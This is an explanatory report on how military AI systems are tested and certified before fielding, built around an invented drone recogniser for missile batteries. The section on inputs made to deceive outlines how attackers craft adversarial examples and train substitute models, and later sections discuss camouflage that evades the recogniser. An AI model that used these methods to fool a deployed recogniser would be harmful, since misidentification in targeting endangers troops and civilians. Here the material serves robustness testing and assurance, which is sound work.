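# Conformity assessment of military AI systems before deployment

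## What conformity assessment is and where it enters a military programme

Conformity assessment means showing, with evidence, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. A laboratory does it by firing steel fragments at sample helmets, and an auditor does it by checking a factory's inspection records. Civilian regulators use it to decide which lifts, pacemakers and radios may go on sale. Armed forces do much the same before they issue new equipment to troops, mostly under the names of test and evaluation, certification and review. They now have to do it for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, including software that engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. The established methods are poorly suited to such software.

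ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint international standard, provides the usual vocabulary. An assessment needs an object, which may be a helmet, a dataset, a design, a person or a claim, and a specified requirement, which is a stated need or expectation. Assessors pick samples and collect evidence by testing, inspection or audit. A reviewer considers whether the evidence is good enough, somebody decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirement, and somebody attests to the result in a statement. For a helmet, the requirement might be to stop a one-gram fragment at 600 metres per second, and the evidence would be the record of the test shots.

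A conformity assessment can find that a system does not meet the specified requirement. A positive finding is not a legal guarantee by itself, and its scope is limited, so a statement about one version of the software covers only that version. The assessor also takes the requirement as given, so if it leaves out something important, a system can conform fully and still be dangerous.

### Who does the assessing

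The ISO/IEC standard classifies assessors by their interest in the object being assessed. The first party provides the object and is normally its maker. The second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who works under the maker's control still does first-party work. A first party's attestation of conformity is called a declaration, and a third party's is called a certification. The standard has no term for attestation by a second party, although most military assessment is second-party.

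An armed force commonly buys, uses and assesses the same system. The US Air Force set up its own Test Center in 1951 to bring aircraft and missile testing under one organisation and reduce accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees trials under realistic conditions, as the senior adviser to the Secretary of Defense on such tests. The assessor and the customer therefore both answer to the Secretary.

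Secrecy is one reason outside bodies have difficulty assessing military AI systems. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that even a public call for bids can show adversaries what American forces cannot yet do. *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a report on a conference of the UN's disarmament research institute, says that classification keeps outside investigators from seeing documentation and source code. The armed forces also control the firing ranges, crews and intelligence on enemy equipment that a realistic trial needs. Civilian product law, including the EU's AI Act, often does not cover military systems.

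A buyer that assesses a system is independent of the developer but still has an interest in acquiring the system. The buyer also needs technical skill to judge the system independently of the developer. Afina and Mannsperger report that organisations buying AI often lack staff who can check a developer's claims, and a buyer that can only read the developer's own results has in effect accepted a first-party declaration. The evidence for the staff shortage is thin. It comes from conference panels where nobody gave a count, and one of the speakers worked for Advai, an AI testing firm that also supported the event.

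CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, describes civilian conformity assessment as a structure of five levels. Level 5 contains the object being assessed and the standards it must meet. Level 4 contains the rules for assessing a particular kind of object, and level 3 the general rules for a kind of assessment, such as product certification. Level 2 consists of the laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, who must prove their competence to the accreditation bodies at level 1. The report also lists the procedures, or modules, from which EU lawmakers choose. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own design and production. In module B, an outside body examines a specimen of the design. In module H1, an outside body assesses both the design and the manufacturer's whole quality system.

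The American military procedure differs in that the US Department of Defense itself writes the requirement, gathers the evidence and makes the decision, with outside scrutiny coming mainly from Congress. The department also uses "accreditation" to mean the official approval of a model, simulation or dataset for a specific use, rather than recognition of a laboratory's competence.

### The working vocabulary

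Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) covers the activities that produce technical evidence about a system. For a driverless supply truck that must use its cameras to brake for people on the road, TEVV would include track runs, simulated runs, and analysis of every case in which the truck failed to stop.

Verification asks whether the truck meets its specification. If the specification requires the truck to stop for a standing adult at 50 metres in 99 of 100 daylight trials, testers run the trials and count the stops. Validation asks whether the truck meets the user's need. The truck could pass those trials and still not meet the convoy's needs, because the specification omitted people who crouch or carry loads. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-agent detector. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, the developer will train a detector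 that seldom misses an attack but sounds so many false alarms that troops cannot use it.

"Validation" can mean showing that a system serves its user, but machine-learning engineers use "validation data" for the examples on which they tune a model during development. A good score on those examples does not show that the system serves its user, so assessors need to know which sense a developer's report uses.

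The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the truck, it might be paved roads, daylight, dry weather and speeds below 40 kilometres an hour. American testers use the term performance envelope, which for an aircraft is a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. A physical machine's behaviour mostly changes gradually inside the envelope, and physicists know where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. The US Department of Defense cautions that a learned system can perform badly in places scattered through the middle of the envelope, and that usually no theory predicts where. A stated ODD therefore gives less assurance for a learned system than for an aircraft.

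Technical robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs change. Those changes could come from mud on the truck's lens, fog outside the operational design domain, or a coat with a printed pattern that stops the software from detecting its wearer. Some engineers call a model robust when small changes in input don't change its output, while others call it robust when its worst performance is still acceptable. The second sense matters more to a commander. Afina and Mannsperger treat resistance to deliberate attack separately, as security testing, because it requires different expertise.

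Residual risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards are working. A truck with a speed limiter and good brakes may still hit a child who steps out from behind a wall two metres ahead. Someone with authority must accept or refuse that risk. A common safeguard in learned systems is runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a simpler, more dependable program when it detects that the learned one may be unreliable. This lowers the risk, but testers must also show that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works and that the fallback can do the job.

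### Why learned software breaks the usual chain

With hand-written software, engineers can trace a requirement to a design and then to lines of code, and each test is linked to the requirement it checks. When a test fails, they find the faulty lines. The same applies to older kinds of AI that follow rules written by people, which the US Department of Defense describes as "just software" from a tester's point of view.

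Machine learning breaks the chain between requirements and program instructions. Engineers choose a type of model, collect examples, usually label them with the right answers, and pick a formula that scores the model's mistakes. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the score is good. A model that recognises images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and none corresponds to an instruction such as "brake for pedestrians". The requirement shapes the model only indirectly, through the examples, the labels and the scoring formula. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, draws the same distinction between logic that people code and logic that a system derives from patterns in data.

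Testers normally try a limited number of conditions and assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them. That assumption often fails for learned models, because a slight change in the input can flip the output. The US Department of Defense concludes that standard test plans tend to overstate how predictable such systems are and to miss their worst behaviour. It wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to assess the worst case by deliberately searching for failures, using each result to choose the next trial.

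Ordinary software cannot be tested exhaustively either. CEN-CENELEC recounts that, for this reason, assessment bodies under the EU's former medical-device rules expected software makers to open their whole development process to inspection. Assessors can inspect the development of learned systems too, focusing more on data and training than on code. A careful process makes good behaviour more likely, but inspection gives less assurance for learned systems because inspectors cannot also read what produces the behaviour, as they can with hand-written code.

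A learned system is opaque in the sense that its engineers generally cannot trace its parameters back to written requirements, or work out from the parameters how the system will behave in conditions nobody has tried. They can read every parameter, rerun the system on a recorded input and log what it does. They can also measure which parts of an image most affected an answer, or check that a change that should make no difference makes none. In some cases they can use mathematical methods to put a bound on the worst error. A supplier's refusal to hand over its model or data is a different problem, which a contract can solve.

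Opacity is also distinct from autonomy, because a machine can act alone on hand-written rules and a learned system may only advise a person. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) provides separate guidance for autonomous systems.

### Ethical requirements

Ethical robustness is the extent to which ethical requirements, such as human control and limits on harm to civilians, still hold when conditions change. If an operator must be able to halt the truck at any moment, that has to remain true when someone jams the radio link.

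Testers can measure whether a system meets some of these requirements. They can record how often an image recogniser mistakes a bus or an ambulance for a military vehicle, and whether the error rate rises at dusk or in snow. They can also time how long an operator takes to switch the system off, and record how often a tired operator notices a wrong answer. Trials cannot measure other requirements, so an assessor checks the documents instead, for example to confirm that they name the officer responsible for using the system and that the person who accepted the residual risk signed for it.

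American rules show how unsettled the boundary is. The US Department of Defense makes five ethical principles part of operational evaluation, so testers must report on whether AI is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. But in a guidebook issued two months later, the department concedes that measures for such principles are not well established, and it puts accountability outside the testers' job. It does call for turning the rule that commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force into a testable hypothesis. Such a hypothesis might be that operators with ten seconds to decide reject nine out of ten wrong proposals.

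Afina and Mannsperger distinguish responsible AI, which supplies the requirements, from AI assurance, which measures whether a system meets them. They note that assurance alone could also confirm that a system meets a harmful specification. They also treat explainability as a precondition of accountability, which is somewhat too strong, because version logs, test records and signatures can show who approved what even when nobody can explain a particular output. However, these records cannot show why the system selected one vehicle and ignored the next, which investigators will also want to know after a wrong strike.

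### From requirement to approval

Military equipment usually passes through the stages below, though the names and the exact order differ between countries.

| Stage | Ordinary purpose | What an AI assessment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The force states what it needs | Wording that testers can check, and a first look at whether suitable data exist |
| Development | A contractor designs and builds the system | Checks on training data and labels, and contract rights to see data and models |
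| Developmental test | Engineers compare the system with its specification | Separate results for average and worst-case performance, and robustness tests |
| Operational test | Typical users try it in realistic conditions | Test data that the developer has never seen, and trials of how users handle errors |
| Safety and legal review | Specialists judge hazards and lawyers judge lawfulness | Error rates and limits of use in a form that non-engineers can apply |
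| Approval to field | A senior official accepts the residual risk | A named version, a stated ODD and conditions for repeating the assessment |

In the American version, as the US Department of Defense described it in February 2025, the gates are called milestones. Milestone A allows work on immature technology to begin, Milestone B allows full engineering development, and Milestone C allows production in small numbers. The decision on full-rate production follows the operational test. Urgent purchases and software can take shorter routes. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that instructions and manuals set the department's requirements, while guidebooks fill in detail.

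Much of the assessment of an AI system takes place early in the programme. A requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous to a tester because it does not specify whether the system must match the best human or the average one, on a good day or a bad one. The contract has to include rights to inspect training data, or the assessor may never see the data. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, urge the Pentagon to start testing at the beginning of a system's life and stop treating it as a single event. Afina and Mannsperger make the same case by analogy with bridge builders, who do not wait until the end to find out whether the bridge will stand.

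Testers who are involved early and help to shape a system may become less impartial about it. Withholding test data from the developer offers partial protection. The US Department of Defense requires an independent test dataset that the developer does not see and that shares no examples with the developer's data. Some of it must be unlike the training data, to show how the system performs under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train it and the data it encounters in use. The department's manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

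Every retraining changes a model's performance, and the US Department of Defense accepts that the size and direction of the change generally cannot be predicted. A programme therefore needs a plan for requalifying an approved system, which means repeating some or all of the assessment after a change. The department's manual requires the programme manager to specify in advance what will trigger new tests once the system is in the field.

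## A worked example: testing a system that recognises missile batteries

This system is invented, and its performance figures are illustrative. An air force wants software that finds anti-aircraft missile batteries in pictures from a reconnaissance drone. Its contractor supplies a neural network, a learned model made of many layers of simple arithmetic. A separate program cuts each picture into crops of one object each, and the network gives every crop a score between 0 and 1. When the score passes a threshold, the drone sends the crop to an analyst as an alarm. The software cannot fire a weapon, but an analyst who accepts an alarm passes the location to people who can fire on it.

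The stated operational design domain (ODD) covers daylight, clear weather, and farmland and open woodland without snow. The drone flies at between 2,000 and 4,000 metres, and the batteries are of three known types and stand uncovered. Within those conditions the air force requires that the recogniser:

- detects at least 95% of batteries;
- raises a false alarm on no more than 2% of other objects;
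- mistakes an ambulance for a battery no more than once in 1,000 encounters.

Ambulances have their own limit because they make up a small part of the traffic. A recogniser that mistook one in ten of them for launchers could still meet the overall 2% limit.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose the drone photographs 1,000 objects on one flight, and 10 of them are missile batteries. The recogniser detects 95% of batteries, so it finds 9.5 of the 10 on average. It also raises false alarms on 2% of the other 990 objects, or 19.8 on average. The analyst therefore receives about 29 alarms, of which only about a third are correct.

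The share of objects that really are batteries is the base rate. If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). The recogniser is the same in every row of this table:

| Batteries among 1,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
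| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 4.5% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of batteries and other vehicles can truthfully report that 98% of alarms were right. On a flight with few batteries, the analyst would still find most of the alarms wrong. Better detection would hardly help, since finding all 10 batteries would raise the share of correct alarms only from 32% to 34%. For 90% of alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

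ISO (2025), in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, treats a change in the mix of inputs as a separate robustness concern. Its example is a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% men. Testers of the battery recogniser cannot measure the base rate on a firing range, because it depends on the enemy and on where the drone flies. But they can report the detection and false-alarm rates separately and show what these imply at several plausible base rates.

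### What a clean run of trials can prove

Suppose testers show the recogniser n pictures of ambulances and it never mistakes one for a missile battery. Its true error rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is called the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

The bound is close to 3/n, so 300 error-free trials give about 1% and 3,000 give about 0.1%. To show that the recogniser meets the ambulance limit of 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 independent trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

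The 5% is the risk of passing a recogniser whose true error rate is exactly at the limit. That risk grows if the contractor can keep submitting new versions. Suppose it submits ten, each with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, and each is tested on 2,995 new pictures. The chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

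Detection is easier to demonstrate because the requirement is looser, but pictures of enemy batteries are scarce. Testers can support a claim of 95% detection with 59 independent sightings and no misses, 93 sightings and one miss, or 124 sightings and two misses. Good systems often fail small tests. A recogniser that truly detects 98% of batteries has only a 30% chance of passing the 59-sighting test and about a 55% chance of passing the 124-sighting test. An air force that can stage only a few dozen sightings will often reject a recogniser that meets its needs, or feel pressure to relax the rule after seeing the result.

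### Many pictures of few places

These calculations assume independent trials, but drone pictures are rarely independent. A drone that circles a village takes dozens of pictures of the same ambulance on the same road in the same light. If the recogniser gets one of them right, it will probably get the others right too.

Suppose the test set has 3,000 pictures, nominally enough for the ambulance limit, but they come from 100 scenes with 30 pictures each. Statisticians measure the similarity within a scene as a correlation, r, which is 0 if pictures of the same scene are as different as any two from the whole set and 1 if they always give the same result. To find the equivalent number of independent pictures, they divide the total by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pictures per scene. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 pictures count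 as about 194 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%, which is 15 times the limit.

More pictures of the same places would not fix this, because at that correlation 100 scenes provide at most as much information as 200 independent pictures. With 30 pictures per scene, testers would need roughly 1,550 scenes to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers cannot estimate it from errors in a test that produced none. They can instead look at how closely the network's scores agree within a scene, or assume the worst case and count each scene once, which gives a bound of about 3%. The design effect is also an approximation here, because statisticians derived it for averages, not for runs without errors. An assessor who reads "3,000 test images, no failures" should still ask first how many places and days the images came from.

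The same similarity can undermine the split between training and test data. If the contractor shuffles all its pictures and sets a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test picture will closely resemble one in the training set. The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) warns that test data collected in the same way as training data can lead developers to overestimate accuracy. It recommends setting rules for dividing the data, then checking for leaks between the parts. For the recogniser, a sensible rule would be to put all pictures of the same site in the same part.

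### Conditions nobody tested

Even a perfect sample supports conclusions only about the conditions it was drawn from. Let b be the upper bound on the error rate inside the tested conditions, and let s be the share of real inputs that fall outside them. The test doesn't limit the error rate outside those conditions, so in the worst case the system gets every such input wrong. The overall error rate could then be as high as (1 − s)b + s.

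For ambulances, b is 0.1% after a full set of independent trials. If 5% of the ambulances the drone meets are in snow, smoke or some other untested condition, the worst case is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from s, so even if testers took a million more pictures on sunny farmland and reduced b to zero, the worst case would still be 5%.

The worst case is pessimistic, because a recogniser seldom fails on everything unfamiliar. But distribution shift can reduce accuracy a lot even when the task stays the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that researchers trained on German traffic signs. It labelled 96.5% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had kept only the types of sign that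 each country shares with Germany and nobody had tried to deceive the network. The error rate was more than three times as high on Belgian signs as on German ones, and more than five times as high on Chinese signs.

In war, an enemy will try to hide targets from the system. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives the example of an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation during the night. A model on a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so the next day it misses batteries that it would have found before. The example is an illustration, and the agency reports no measurements. The agency proposes retraining the model before the next mission, but the model would then have to be requalified overnight.

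An assessor should read s differently in this example because the enemy determines it by choosing how many batteries to cover. For ambulances, weather and terrain determine the share in untested conditions, and the air force can estimate it from records. If the recogniser misses up to 5% of uncovered batteries and the enemy covers half of all batteries, the worst case is a miss rate of 52.5%. If the enemy covers them all, the worst case is 100%, and the air force can learn nothing about the next flight from last month's test results.

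The analyst might not notice if camouflage made the system miss most of the batteries. Suppose it cuts detection from 95% to 20% on the flight with 10 batteries. True alarms fall from 9.5 to 2, while false alarms stay at 19.8. The analyst now sees about 22 alarms instead of 29, which looks much like a quieter day, even though fewer than one alarm in ten is correct.

To reduce this risk, the European Defence Agency's annex recommends collecting data under varied light and sensor positions, filling gaps with synthetic images, and testing with blur and changes in brightness. It also recommends software that, while the system is in use, flags inputs unlike the training data. If this software flagged 90% of the ambulances in untested conditions and passed them to a person, the worst case in the ambulance example would fall from 5.1% to about 0.6%. Testers would need examples of unfamiliar conditions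 to support the 90% figure, though, and they can include only conditions they have thought of.

### Inputs made to deceive

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. To make one, an attacker with a copy of the recogniser calculates how changing each pixel would affect the score for "battery". They then adjust every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score, and repeat until the answer changes. An attacker without a copy can send the system many queries and train a substitute on its answers.

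Testers can run the same attacks themselves. ISO's draft proposes measuring the share of inputs that the network gets wrong when an attack may change each one by up to a fixed amount. It names two standard methods: the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent, which takes many. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better search might have succeeded. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems called SoundnessBench, whose designers hid harmful inputs that are hard to find with projected gradient descent.

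Developers have responded with defences such as adversarial training, in which they train the model on attacked images. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a long cycle in which researchers have broken one defence after another, because an attacker needs only one method that the defender did not consider. The European Defence Agency's annex also finds that no single defence covers every vulnerability and that defences may reduce ordinary performance. Researchers therefore began to look for guarantees that do not depend on the method of attack.

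The usual guarantee is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ no further than ε from x. The definition depends on how one measures distance. One common measure is the largest change to any single colour value, so an ε of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

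A guarantee of local robustness applies to one picture and does not extend to other samples in the dataset (ISO, 2023). Global properties hold for all valid inputs, but engineers can state them usefully only when each input has its own meaning, such as the distance to another aircraft. They cannot do this for images, because a single pixel has no such meaning.

### Certifying robustness by proof

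Formal verification is one way to certify local robustness. The verifier replaces each pixel with the range of values it may take, then calculates the range each later layer can produce. If the lowest possible score for "battery" is above the highest possible score for "other", no permitted change can alter the answer.

A toy version has two pixels, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, and a network that outputs "battery" when 3 times the first minus 2 times the second is above zero. The unaltered input gives 0.8. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the worst case is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the output cannot change. If each can change by up to 0.2, the worst case is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2, and the verifier has found a counterexample.

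A real network has many layers, and its units switch on or off depending on their inputs. The calculated ranges widen at each layer until they often include outcomes that could never happen. Verifiers then split the problem into cases, for example with a given unit on or off, and check each case separately. The number of cases can grow so quickly that a run may end without an answer, rather than with a proof or a counterexample.

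Ladner and colleagues include recent results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The researchers checked 10,000 test pictures per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each, with α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 contest. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes.

| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
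|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The CIFAR-10 networks built to withstand the larger change get far fewer ordinary pictures right, at 57% compared with about 84%. With such a guarantee, the air force's recogniser would miss more batteries even when nobody is trying to fool it. Its task is easier than theirs because it chooses between two answers rather than 10 or 200, so its figures could be much better. But these are current results from specialists in certified training, and they concern changes that a person would hardly see.

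Proofs are also harder for large images and networks. The contest's object-detection problem uses pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network to make the proofs feasible. The contest does include a network with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it, and some of those let just one pixel change.

Assessors also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 955 times. Vibecheck, which two researchers wrote with an AI coding assistant in about two months, came second and made no such errors. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the drone's chip rounds numbers. ISO's draft therefore recommends further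 statistical tests after developers move a network to different hardware.

### Certifying robustness by vote

In randomised smoothing, the tester makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. If nearly all the noisy copies get the same answer, a small deliberate change to the original picture cannot change the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the method works with any classifier without modification. Because the tester needs only the network's answers, a buyer could apply it to a recogniser whose parameters the contractor refuses to disclose.

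*RRISE* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the guarantee. If σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability of the leading answer, which must be above one half, the answer stays the same for any change to the input within a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability function, and the distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Testers cannot know p exactly, so they use a lower confidence bound.

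The earlier arithmetic for clean trials gives that bound. If the system labels all 2,995 noisy copies of a battery picture "battery", the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.999. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09, so with σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the certified distance is about 0.77. These trials really are independent, because the tester generates the noise. Additional copies also cost much less than additional flights.

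Certification still takes a lot of computing time. *RRISE* reports that the standard method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture and more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 pictures. At that rate, certifying the 1,000 objects from one flight would take about 30 hours on a single processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method nearly ten times faster. The paper also shows how quickly guarantees shrink as the changes to a picture grow. On CIFAR-10, the best of the earlier methods it lists certified 69.8% of pictures at a distance of 0.5 and 29.2% at a distance of 3, where distance is the sum of the changes to all the values. Without training on noisy pictures, the earlier methods managed about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

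The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, not to the network on its own, so the air force would have to deploy the voting version of the recogniser.

### Why neither method covers a new disguise

Unlike attack testing, however extensive, both methods can rule out attacks that nobody has yet invented. This only applies to attacks within the certified distance, and camouflage lies far outside it.

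In the smoothing example, the certified distance was 0.77. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate does not cover even that change. A branch across a launcher changes hundreds of pixels, many by far more than the 8 steps in the hardest row of the table above.

Testers cannot solve this by choosing a larger ε. A distance large enough to include every picture of a battery under branches would also include pictures of branches with no battery beneath them, and a recogniser that gave the same answer to all of these would be useless. Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing, since camouflage can make a picture of a battery closer to one of branches alone than to one of an uncovered battery.

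Some researchers certify robustness to more meaningful changes. ISO's standard on formal methods gives the example of proving that a system still recognises a car when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. In one of the contest problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the task is to determine whether the classifier gets all of them right. Another problem involves a moving camera, but the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The air force could commission a network that generates images of camouflaged batteries and try to prove that the system recognises every battery the network can generate. The proofs would not cover netting, foliage or decoys that the network had not learned to generate.

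Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence science agency, make the more basic objection that a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly, not that the answer is right. A classifier that gave every picture the same answer would always earn a certificate. If the enemy has disguised a battery so well that the recogniser labels it "other", that label may well be certified. An analyst who takes the certificate as a sign of safety would then be more confident in a wrong answer. The researchers add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to search for adversarial examples, so only trusted people should have access to them. They also note that the usual guarantees are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the picture.

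This criticism applies more to how people use certificates than to the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified distance. That guarantee could matter to the air force if it fears tampering with the drone's video feed. An intruder there might prefer changes that nobody can see, but an enemy on the ground has no reason to keep changes small.

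Physical disguises therefore need physical trials, because a pattern that works on a computer may fail outdoors, where haze, viewing angle and camera noise all alter it. A team would build mock launchers, cover them with paint, netting, branches and printed patterns, and fly the drone over them at different heights and times of day. The sample size should be the number of disguises, however many pictures the drone takes. If 20 disguises all fail to fool the recogniser, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that would succeed is about 14%. This bound holds only if the 20 are a random sample of what the enemy might use, and an enemy who learns how the recogniser works will pick the disguise most likely to beat it. It would be better to give an independent team time, materials and access to the recogniser, and to record how much effort it needs to succeed.

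### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. The first part is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods (ISO, 2021). The second part, from 2023, is a full standard on formal methods. The third, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025, and ISO (2026) lists a comment period from 2 February to 27 March 2026.

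The draft would require the air force and its contractor to do much of what this example calls for. They would have to define the intended domain and the disturbances the recogniser should withstand, and set and justify pass marks before the assessment. They would test each disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations, such as haze at a low sun angle. The test data would have to represent the domain and, as far as practical, be independent of the training data in content as well as in file name. Once the recogniser was in service, they would regularly collect new pictures and use them to check the recogniser against the same pass marks, more often where the risk was higher.

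However, the draft sets no pass marks. They depend on the task, the context and good practice. A contractor could therefore choose a lenient limit, justify it in writing and still conform. The air force has to decide for itself that mistaking one ambulance in 1,000 for a missile battery is acceptable and one in 100 is not.

The draft is also unclear about where camouflage belongs. It distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain, which includes rare events, from robustness outside it, but discusses distribution shift under both headings. If covered batteries count as a rare event inside the domain, the contract requires the recogniser to find them, and the contractor is responsible when it does not. If they lie outside the domain, a miss breaches no requirement, and the air force has a recogniser that stops working when the enemy covers its batteries with branches. The ODD of the invented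 recogniser mentions only uncovered batteries, so its contractor would not be responsible for missing covered ones.

### What the tests establish and what they leave open

With enough independent scenes, the tests described here can establish:

- the detection and false-alarm rates inside the ODD, with stated confidence;
- how many alarms an analyst should expect to be wrong at a given base rate;
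- an upper bound on rare errors, such as mistaking an ambulance for a battery;
- how much performance falls under each disturbance that the testers tried;
- for particular pictures, that no change within a stated distance alters the answer.

They leave open:

- the base rate on the next flight;
- how often real inputs will fall outside the tested conditions, especially where the enemy decides;
- how the recogniser responds to a disguise that nobody has tried;
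- whether a certified answer is correct;
- whether the results still hold after retraining;
- whether the error rates are low enough to justify using the recogniser.

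## From test results to a decision: claims-based assurance

The air force still has to decide whether to field the recogniser, and test reports alone do not settle that. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Here the claim would be that the recogniser is useful and safe enough for reconnaissance flights. The evidence would include the trial results, and the argument would include reasons to treat trials over a firing range as a good guide to flights over enemy territory.

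Engineers first used such arguments for safety, and they call those arguments safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces them to accidents such as the fires at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957 and on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Most safety cases make their claim more probable but don't prove it.

An assurance case can have a clear claim and plenty of evidence and still fail because the evidence doesn't support the claim. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers examine a particular version of a system under particular conditions, so the results support a claim about the fielded system only as far as that version and those conditions match real use. The study reviewed 240 documented test practices to see whether they suit AI agents, which pursue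 goals over many steps using software tools. The practices could not support broad claims about an agent, though mature methods might support narrower ones. The study excludes classical machine learning, so this finding does not apply to the recogniser, but the recogniser's testers face the same problem of matching trials to real use.

### The American framework

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose using such arguments to approve AI for the American armed forces. Most of them work in the US Department of Defense's AI office, and the others work at the MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

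The claims-based framework is meant to help field military AI faster without missing serious risks. Separate offices now review performance, safety, cyber security and ethics, each with its own vocabulary. A security team may look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's moving parts, and neither notices that a printed patch could make the robot swerve. Developers also rerun similar tests to satisfy each office. The framework combines all the evidence in one argument, and developers can reuse existing test reports and safety records.

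The top claim is the same for every system. It is that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. The work then has three phases:

- **Prepare.** The developer describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, breaks the top claim into sub-claims, and plans what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will judge it.
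- **Establish.** The developer tests the system, fixes problems, checks the fixes and adds the results to the case, repeating this until the stakeholders accept it.
- **Maintain.** The programme monitors the fielded system, deals with incidents, controls versions, and reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

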